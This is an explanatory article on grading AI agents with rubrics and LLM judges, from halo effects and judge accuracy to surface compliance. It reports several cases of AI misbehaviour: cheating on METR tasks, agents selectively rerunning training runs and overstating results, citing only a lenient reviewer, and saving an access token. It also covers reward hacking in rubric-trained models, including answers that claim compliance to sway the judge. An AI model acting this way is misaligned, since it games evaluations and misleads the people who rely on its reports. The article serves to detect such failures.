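An experiment can separate the two explanations. The tester has the grader score "errors corrected" for the same ledger twice, once with a terse memo and once with a polished one. Any consistent difference is halo, because the corrections are identical. Saal and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued that only experiments can show the strong form of halo, in which an impression changes a score even though the grader has all the information needed to judge that criterion independently. In the weaker form,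 the grader uses the impression only to fill in missing information or interpret ambiguous evidence.

### Do LLM judges show more halo than people?

In the essay audit, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to remove the effects of quality, severity and difficulty from the scores. If what was left of a judge's scores still rose and fell together across criteria, this suggested halo. The leftover correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained people. The difference was just above the threshold of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance.

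But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, and the people had scored English essays on different criteria. So Sunkavalli had the judges score two of the English sets on the same criteria as the people, and analysed everyone's scores together:

| English essays | Judges: range | Judges: median | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
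| Set 8 (long narratives) | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and no judge showed more halo than the person who showed the most on either set. But this comparison isn't conclusive either, because the estimates depend heavily on the analysis. The same people's scores had given values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed without the judges. Sunkavalli also added the check only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as unresolved. So far, there is no good evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people.

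### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

Autorubric uses separate calls to stop one verdict from influencing the next. Sunkavalli tested separate calls with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Portuguese essays. The leftover correlation fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

That makes separate calls a sensible choice when people will use the scores on individual criteria, for example to find out what an agent does badly. It doesn't show that the scores became more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran its LLM judges both with separate calls and with one call for all the criteria, and the choice did not change its main conclusions about accuracy. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the cost rises much less.

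Separate calls can also narrow the range of the totals by making scores on different criteria less correlated. When those scores rise and fall together, their differences add up instead of partly cancelling, which spreads the totals out. With five equally weighted criteria, reducing the average correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the standard deviation of the totals about 13% smaller, even if the spread of scores on each criterion stays the same. A team that switches to separate calls should recheck its judge's spread ratio and any cut-off that depends on the total.

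## What a grader must see to judge an agent's work

Scored examples and recalibration can make a grader more accurate, but neither helps if the grader can't see what it has to judge. This is rarely a problem with an essay, because the text is all there is to judge. An agent takes many steps before its final answer, and some leave no trace in the document a grader is most likely to read.

### The evidence an agent leaves behind

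In the ledger task, the deliverable is the corrected ledger with its memo. The memo is also a self-report, meaning the agent's own account of what it did. The trace includes the commands that the agent ran and what they returned. The agent may also have changed the system it worked in, for example by deleting a file or sending an email. Different criteria need different parts of this evidence:

| Kind of criterion | Example | Evidence that can settle it |
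|---|---|---|
| Result | The agent corrected all 12 errors. | The original and finished ledgers, with the receipts or an answer key |
| Process | The agent compared the totals with the bank statement. | The trace, including what each command returned |
| Honesty of the report | The memo describes the agent's work truthfully and omits nothing important. | The memo, compared with the ledger and the trace |
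| Side effects | The agent changed nothing that it should have left alone. | The ledger and the rest of the system, before and after the work |

A grader must read a trace carefully, because agents often announce steps that they never take or that fail. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) told their human annotators that a plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it. Where it mattered, the annotators had to check both the command and its result.

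Evidence in the trace can also change the score for a task that the agent seems to have completed. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long people take) at which the model succeeds half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if attempts with detected cheating counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust, but a grader who saw only whether each task ended in success would have had no reason to doubt the higher one.

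Sometimes the task itself lacks the evidence a grader needs. For example, a rubric might require a comparison with a bank statement that nobody gave the agent. *WorkGenesis* checks for this by having an agent attempt each new task. For every rubric item that doesn't get full credit, the system decides whether the agent, the rubric, the task or some combination of them was at fault. It repairs faulty rubrics and tasks, and discards a task if the same item is still faulty after three rounds. People who write their own rubrics could do the same by hand before blaming an agent for a low score.

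### What each grader would see in the ledger task

Suppose a grader reads only the three memos. B's memo is the best written, and in it the agent claims to have checked every entry, so the grader ranks B first. If the grader also believes the claim and gives B full marks for errors corrected, B's score under the simple rubric rises from 5.5 to 10 out of 10.

More evidence changes the order:

| What the grader has | What the grader can find out | Best output |
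|---|---|---|
| Memos only | B has the clearest memo and makes the broadest claim. | B |
| Also the finished ledgers and the receipts | A has one wrong entry, C has three and B has eight. | A |
| Also the original ledger | C corrected all 12 errors but damaged three correct entries. | A or C, depending on the penalty for damage |
| Also the traces | B opened fewer than half of the entries. | A or C, as before |

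Without the original ledger, the grader can't tell whether C overlooked three errors or introduced them. The owner would want to know, because an agent that introduces errors is risky to use on a ledger that is mostly correct.

Only the traces show whether B's claim is true, though they don't change which output is best. The eight remaining errors make the claim suspicious, but a careless agent could have opened every entry and missed them. A grader who has the ledgers but no trace can show that B did bad work, but not that it lied about it.

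### How well LLM judges check individual items

A judge with the right evidence still has to find the relevant part and interpret it correctly. Peng and colleagues tested this on 2,458 yes/no rubric items, each paired with one agent's output. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 coding agents' traces. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the traces about 49,400, roughly the length of a short book.

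Hired annotators and an in-house group each labelled every item without seeing the other group's labels or the judges' verdicts. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (Cohen's kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. The researchers had already removed items that were subjective, that combined several independent conditions, or that depended on missing information. Judges probably do worse on everyday rubrics, which contain many such items.

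Eighteen models then acted as judges. The table gives their balanced accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, where guessing would score 50:

| Type of item | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Median of 18 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Reports: numbers and dates | 93 | 94 | 91 |
| Reports: logic | 86 | 96 | 87 |
| Reports: facts | 91 | 94 | 89 |
| Traces: requested outcome | 86 | 85 | 81 |
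| Traces: planning | 93 | 84 | 81 |
| Traces: tool use | 90 | 90 | 76 |
| Traces: system and project rules | 89 | 87 | 76 |

The best judges did about as well as the human annotators. Averaged over the four types, Gemini scored 94.7 on reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on traces, while the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5. But this comparison favours the annotators, because any label both groups chose became the correct answer.

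Most judges were much less accurate on traces than on reports, especially on items about tool use and rules. But small differences between judges on traces mean little, because tool use and planning have only about 90 items each, and agents failed 17% of the trace items overall. If that share holds for both types, misjudging one more failed item lowers a judge's balanced accuracy on that type by about three points.

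The results also don't show that judges can tell whether a report is true. The judges saw the question and the report, but not the agent's sources. They could check whether the report contained a required fact, but they couldn't check its other claims against the sources. Similarly, judges of coding work read the trace but did not run the code.

Peng and colleagues examined wrong verdicts and found two common mistakes, one of which was that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence. For example, one item required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini marked the item as met because the report gave that period as its time frame, but the report also contained older material, which Gemini missed. This mistake is a particular danger for items that contain words like "all", "never" or "no", such as "the agent altered no correct entry", because one supporting example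 can't show that they are met.

Judges also added their own requirements. One answer described the right filters for a coding tool, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it because it didn't call them a necessary safeguard. DeepSeek V4 Pro once replaced the rubric's requirement that messages be in Chinese, accepting English because the user had written in English.

Some of these disagreements may have arisen because the annotators had more detailed rules than the judges. But stricter instructions didn't reliably help. On a fifth of the items, telling judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on traces by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

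Asking about four or five items in one call made all six judges in this test less accurate on traces, often by more than 20 points. On reports, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. These results are a better reason to use separate calls than the evidence on halo effects, at least when the judge has to search a long trace.

Repeating each call three to five times and taking the majority verdict usually helped a little. Voting helps only on items that the judge gets right more than half the time. If a judge is right 60% of the time on an item, a majority of nine votes is right about 73% of the time, but at 40%, the majority is right about 27% of the time. This is probably why GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on traces fell by 3.6 points with nine votes.

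### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial work, relies on agreement between models instead of human labels. The researchers collected 1,723 documents written by professionals in China's financial industry, such as research reports and compliance analyses. For each of 57 occupations, a language model looked for features of good work in at least 20 documents. The researchers kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of those documents and turned them into weighted criteria.

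The method can recover standards that a task description leaves out, such as the risk disclosures that analysts routinely include. Wang and colleagues compared its rubrics with ones that a model wrote from the task description alone, and measured what share of the standards found in other professional documents each rubric covered. In 30 occupations with familiar kinds of document, coverage was nearly equal, at 90.7% and 89.2%. In 27 occupations with more specialised documents, the professional examples raised coverage from 78.0% to 99.1%.

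However, a feature can be common without being good. If most analysts copy the same empty paragraph into their reports, this procedure could make that paragraph a criterion. Smith and Kendall's experts collected examples of good and bad performance and rated how good each one was, which helps to distinguish good features from those that are only common.

Wang and colleagues then used 20 tasks to compare three agents with the professionals. Judges from four model families (GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini) each scored every document three times:

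| Source of the work | Tasks won (of 20) | Mean score out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 8 | 73.7 | 68.5–78.9 |
| Codex | 3 | 70.3 | 64.4–76.2 |
| Qoder | 2 | 70.2 | 65.6–74.7 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 69.6 | 62.7–76.6 |

The human lead is too small to establish with only 20 tasks, and ties counted as human wins. Wang and colleagues took their criteria from other human documents of the same type. This avoided the bias of treating the human document under comparison as the model answer, but the criteria may still favour human conventions.

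The four judges gave the same verdict in 89.5% of comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.76. Agreement was high partly because the researchers had revised or removed criteria on which evaluators disagreed, and required a kappa of at least 0.75. They may have lost some criteria that need professional judgement, because graders are most likely to differ on those.

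Agreement is also a poor measure of how often the judges are right. When two judges disagree on a yes/no item, one of them must be wrong, so 10.5% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least about 5%. The error rate could be much higher, because judges who make the same mistake agree. For example, two judges who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the items if their mistakes were independent, and on all of them if their mistakes were identical.

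Judges are more likely to make the same mistake when they all lack the same evidence. Four judges who read only B's memo might all wrongly accept that the agent checked every entry, and so agree perfectly. Showing one of them the trace would help expose the mistake, but adding a fifth judge who read only the memo wouldn't.

Different models don't always make the same mistakes. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the sets of wrong verdicts from Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on traces, on average. So disagreement between models is a good way to find items that a person should check, but it won't find the items they all get wrong. No independent practitioners checked the verdicts in FinProBench, so nobody knows whether the professionals missed a quarter of the points or the rubric and judges undervalued their work.

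### Turning criteria into programs

A program can check some criteria by inspecting the deliverable directly. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a document or building a spreadsheet, that take people 2.32 hours on average. One reason was to keep scores comparable when judge models change.

The programs first check that the file opens, has the right format and remains editable. If it fails any of these checks, the task scores zero. An agent that returned the ledger as a picture would get nothing, even if every figure was right. The programs then add 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement met, depending on how hard it is to meet, and subtract 1, 3 or 5 for each kind of damage, depending on how hard it is to repair. The score is the usual normalised sum of these points, with a floor of zero.

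If each corrected error in the ledger earns 1 point and each damaged entry loses 1, A gets 11 out of 12, C gets 9 and B gets 4. Ledgers with fewer wrong entries score higher. The program needs only an answer key for the 12 errors and a copy of the original ledger to check the other entries against.

Writing such programs takes more work than this example suggests. In OfficeVal, a language model drafted each rubric, experts revised it, and a coding agent turned it into a program. The experts then scored agents' files by hand and compared their verdicts with the program's, item by item. Disagreements had four causes: a bug in the program, an ambiguous item, experts who interpreted the item differently, or a valid solution that the program didn't recognise. Zhou and colleagues repeated the process until they considered the scores close enough, but don't report a final rate of agreement.

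The human results raise some doubt about whether the programs grade correctly. The best of five models, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91 out of 100. People scored only 27.79, even though Zhou and colleagues counted the best human submission for each task. That submission scored zero in 29% of the tasks, yet an expert had to accept each person's work before it counted as finished. The experts may have missed serious faults, since they didn't check every detail, or the programs may reject work that an employer would accept.

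None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results don't show what the strongest agents can do. A more recent test used six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the group's standard for employees.

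Criteria that require interpretation are the hardest to turn into programs. Zhou and colleagues rewrote subjective items as observable properties and removed requirements that they couldn't evaluate reliably. A rewritten item is easier to score, but it no longer measures quite the same thing. For example, a program can check that a memo fits on one page and has no sentence longer than 30 words, but a memo can pass both checks and still confuse its reader.

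Honesty is also hard to check. A program that inspects only the finished file can't detect that B's claim is false. If it also had the trace, it could list the entries B opened, but a person or model would still have to interpret the memo's claims. Unexpected damage is hard to check for too, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every way to spoil a file. In the ledger, a program can flag any change outside the 12 errors, but in a redesigned slide deck almost everything is supposed to change, so simply comparing it with the original won't show which changes are damage.

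It therefore makes sense to use programs to check exact results and known kinds of damage, and readers to judge the rest. Readers need to know where to look, so the revised anchors in *Trace2Eval* specified the evidence to inspect.

### Checking research reports against the work

An agent's research report is especially hard to judge from the text alone, because it may summarise hundreds of experiments that the reader never saw. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that shows what can go wrong. Two agents, based on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with those of SDPO, a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

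GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement, but its write-up claimed an improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. If the scores of identical runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

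The write-ups also described their methods as if they were new and useful, while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a judge that checked each sentence against the trace might find nothing false. The rubric also needs an item about omissions, such as "the report says how many runs the agent made and how it chose the one it reports". The grader needs a full list of the runs to apply this item.

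The trace was just as important for interpreting the highest score, which went to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The agent based its method on a partial copy of SDPO and didn't say so, but the researchers could see in the trace that it had searched the code for "SDPO". They concluded that the score came mostly from memory.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each of the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised the choice of data, conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and writing that was hard to follow.

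The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could easily have detected.

The research team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had happened, according to its shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. So these papers were largely honest reports of poor research, and a grader who gave them high marks for honesty should still have rejected them.

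The logs also showed that one agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository. This side effect had nothing to do with the quality of the papers, and someone who read only the finished paper would not have known about it.

The agents' statements about the quality of their papers were less reliable than their accounts of the experiments. The agents had access to several AI reviewers, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

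The AI reviews identified many of the faults the experts found, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. Telling the two apart would require giving the same reviewers good papers too.

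## Surface compliance: meeting the criteria without doing the work well

Even a grader with all the evidence scores only what the rubric covers, so poor work can still earn a high score. Surface compliance means meeting the stated criteria, or appearing to, without the quality those criteria are meant to measure. It doesn't require intent to deceive. A student who has learned what examiners look for can produce it, and so can a model whose training rewarded high scores.

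### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Surface compliance can get a high score because the grader makes a mistake or because the rubric has a gap. Suppose the ledger rubric includes the criterion "The memo gives the old and new amount for every changed entry." An agent's memo begins "Old and new amounts for all changes appear below", but the list below has only the new amounts. The criterion is sound, but a grader that relies on the memo's opening sentence will wrongly mark it as met.

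Output C damaged three correct entries but still got full marks on the 14-item checklist. Every verdict was right, but the rubric had no item that covered the damage.

Giving the same work and rubric to a more careful grader can distinguish the two problems. The memo without old amounts loses the point it had received, but C keeps all 14 points. Paying for a better judge therefore fixes only the first problem.

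Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a criterion asks for a reason beside each changed entry, and an agent writes "corrected to match records" beside every one. A strict grader might say that this isn't a reason, while a literal one would accept it. In the second case, the fault lies with the rubric's author, who wanted notes that help the owner check each change but didn't say so.

### Following a clear specification

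An agent that cuts its memo from two pages to one because the rubric asks for one is doing what the owner wanted, so this isn't surface compliance. One way to check for surface compliance is to show the work to someone who needs it but hasn't seen the rubric. If it serves that person well, it doesn't matter that the agent wrote it to meet the rubric.

For some tasks, the criteria cover everything that matters. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) criticizes the use of rubrics in universities, but exempts technical projects that graders can judge entirely by whether a solution works, how efficiently it runs and how it handles difficult cases. The figures in the ledger are similar, because if every entry matches its receipt, there is nothing more for the agent to get right about them.

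Telling people the criteria also has benefits. Jönsson and Prins, in their edited research collection *Transparency in Assessment*, note evidence that explicit criteria may improve students' performance, reduce their anxiety and help them manage their own learning. Sadler lists further arguments for explicit criteria: students can shape their work to the task, everyone's work faces the same standard, and students can see how they got their grades. The same arguments apply to agents. If nobody tells an agent that the owner wants a memo, a low score for leaving it out is weak evidence of whether the agent can write one.

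### Criteria compliance in education

Teachers encountered surface compliance long before anyone graded AI agents. *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley and colleagues, 2005) covers schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education in England and Wales. The researchers interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessment, from tutors to senior staff at awarding bodies.

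They found that clear criteria had helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Clear criteria also let tutors coach learners in detail. Tutors commented on repeated drafts, told learners which evidence to put in their portfolios, and asked leading questions while observing them at work. A learner who answers a leading question correctly meets the criterion, but the assessor doesn't find out whether the learner would have thought of the answer alone.

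Torrance and colleagues concluded that coaching towards clear criteria made learners more likely to succeed, but asked "succeed at what?" In a later article on the same research, *Assessment as learning?*, Torrance (2007) argued that assessment had come to dominate the learning experience, with "criteria compliance" replacing learning.

The interviews are good evidence that coaching was widespread, but weaker evidence that it replaced learning, because the researchers didn't compare how much people learned with and without explicit criteria. Some of the extra qualifications may reflect skills that learners gained by redrafting their work.

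Sadler's objection is more fundamental because it applies even when nobody coaches the students. Experienced graders sometimes judge a piece mediocre overall even though it does well on every criterion, or brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on each one. Sadler's main explanation is that any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Scoring each criterion separately also ignores how qualities combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and the qualities in any pair might matter more in combination than they do separately.

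A grader may notice only while reading that the rubric omits a crucial quality. The grader can't openly count it, because students were promised that only the listed criteria would matter. According to Sadler, some graders quietly adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall view. These adjustments would look like a halo effect in the score statistics.

Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Someone tries to find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. The list passes if both attempts fail. The second attempt is a search for surface compliance. Someone writing the ledger rubric could try to produce the worst output that still gets full marks, and might soon think of damaging correct entries.

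Sadler drew these observations from conversations with academics and doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. When the overall judgement conflicts with the total, the rubric isn't necessarily wrong. Sadler acknowledges that halo effects, drifting standards and the previous piece of work affect overall judgements, and that no independent measure can show which of two conflicting grades is correct.

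### Nonsense essays with top marks

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes an extreme case. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program that writes a long, meaningless essay from up to three keywords. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, where a program called e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Every essay scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6.

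E-rater estimates writing quality from features that a computer can measure, such as an essay's length and how rare its words are. In ordinary essays, these features tend to accompany good writing, so a program can use them to predict human scores. They stop being a reliable sign of quality when someone produces them without writing well. Of the 16 essays with top marks, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, close to the 1,000-word limit.

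Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS, which developed e-rater, expected that such essays might get unfairly high scores and looked for a way to detect them automatically without flagging genuine ones. Perelman objects that no student could run the program during an exam. Students could still memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and a detector built for one program's output would probably miss essays written this way.

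How much students gain from such tactics is less clear. Perelman cites an ETS study in which replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly. But on average, e-rater scored essays by students from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that some of these students might have memorised long passages, which human raters could recognise as slightly off topic.

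An LLM judge assesses meaning much better than e-rater did and would probably reject the nonsense. But a criterion can still measure a quality incompletely, and training can unintentionally teach an agent to meet the criterion without improving the quality.

### Training a model on rubric scores

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without improving what the score is meant to measure. The researchers trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric.

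During training, one LLM judge scored the answers. In each subject, the researchers ran training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then checked the answers against the same rubrics. If the training judge's scores rose much faster than the panel's, the model was probably learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

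To measure this, the researchers compared the answers every 25 training steps, using 300 test questions per subject. They looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits five criteria with weights of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 1, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

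| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

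The model improved at first. With the weak judge, its medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 out of 1, then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising until near the end. Its HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

This gap between the judge's scores and the panel's is better evidence than the exploitation rate alone, which could rise even if the number of false credits stayed the same. Once a model stops improving, it meets few new criteria, so verdicts that change at random make up a larger share of the new credits.

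The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are also hard to interpret because the panel may not be more accurate than it. When the researchers compared both with human experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100 in both medicine and science, and the panel members had 79 to 81. Some of the mistakes attributed to the strong judge may therefore be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini did worse, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which supports calling it the weaker judge.

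### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it.

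With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow partway through training. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it could help a team decide when to stop training. This timing is more convincing evidence than the difference's correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, because two measures that both improve and then level off will usually correlate strongly.

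This test also gives some support to explicit criteria. Before any training, showing the model the medical rubrics raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75. That is about twice the highest score it reached without seeing the rubrics when trained with the weak judge. The model could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were. But the researchers graded these answers only with the rubrics, so we can't tell whether the answers were better overall.

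### How judges gave credit for unmet criteria

Across the four main runs, the researchers found 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error:

| Error | Share | Example from the study | Equivalent in the ledger task |
|---|---|---|---|
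| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation. The judge accepted several examples without checking for this. | The memo must name an unresolved error and say what the owner should do. It only names the error. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer made a recommendation but didn't explain why it was necessary, as the criterion required. | The memo must explain each change. It lists the changes, and the judge infers the reasons. |
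| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the one required. | The memo must report a comparison with the bank statement. It reports one with last month's ledger. |

The instructions required the judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so unclear instructions don't explain the partial credit. Peng and colleagues also found that judges accepted partial evidence when checking reports and traces.

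The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The researchers think this suggests that the errors are a general limitation of grading with rubrics, not a quirk of one model. This is plausible, but the share of each error type is only a rough estimate. GPT-5.4 was on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements on which it had already given a verdict, and the same pair of models described and sorted every case.

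All three errors probably reward answers that mention many topics but say little about any of them. A longer answer gives a careless judge more chances to find something that resembles what the criterion requires.

### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

Training can also produce text that does nothing for the user but could lead the judge to give a higher score. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as the reward to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the project, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. B's claim to have checked every entry could influence a judge in the same way.

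In one example, a user asked for about five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. One version of the model added a note after each joke explaining which requirements the joke met. It then praised the whole set, revised one joke and printed them all again. Another user wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. A model trained with an ordinary LLM judge wrote the invitation, tried to count the exclamation marks and rewrote the text several times.

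He and colleagues report that a specially trained judge resisted such text better, and that adding two criteria aimed at the problem eliminated it in their experiments. But cleaner text doesn't always follow the instructions better. The invitation from the model trained with that judge had no commentary but had ten exclamation marks, when the limit was five.

These are selected examples, and He and colleagues don't report how often such text appeared. The examples also don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since some of the repeated rewriting may have been a clumsy attempt to meet the limit.

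### Better grading didn't solve the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a strong judge is enough to prevent reward hacking. They compared how the original model and the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B answered 500 medical questions. The three panel members judged the answers twice, once with the question's rubric and once without it.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. A majority of the panel picked a winner both times on 432 questions. On 304 of these, it chose the trained model when it had the rubric and the original when it didn't. Differences in skill between judges can't explain this reversal, because the same three models judged both times.

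Without the rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers covered more, but the panel thought they were worse in every other way. They were also nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086.

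Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality. According to ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 after training with the strong one. But even in science, the model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without rubrics.

### Presence and absence criteria

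The researchers suspect that the rubrics caused this decline by rewarding content much more than they penalised faults. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning. An absence criterion requires an error or fault to be absent. An LLM sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. The last two columns show how much of each kind's weight the answers earned:

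| Kind of criterion | Share of total weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
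| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids other specified faults | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% didn't fit either group.

This imbalance arises because a medical expert can list the facts that a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could mislead. Under such a rubric, an added paragraph can earn points for each required fact it contains and rarely loses any for a mistake, so the gains outweigh the few penalties when the points are summed.

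Safety warnings are a good example of surface compliance. The criteria for them reward sentences such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer. The share of points earned for warnings more than doubled, the largest gain of any kind, but the panel's rating of the answers' safety fell slightly.

The ledger checklist is even less balanced, since all 14 of its items are presence criteria.

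### Other possible explanations

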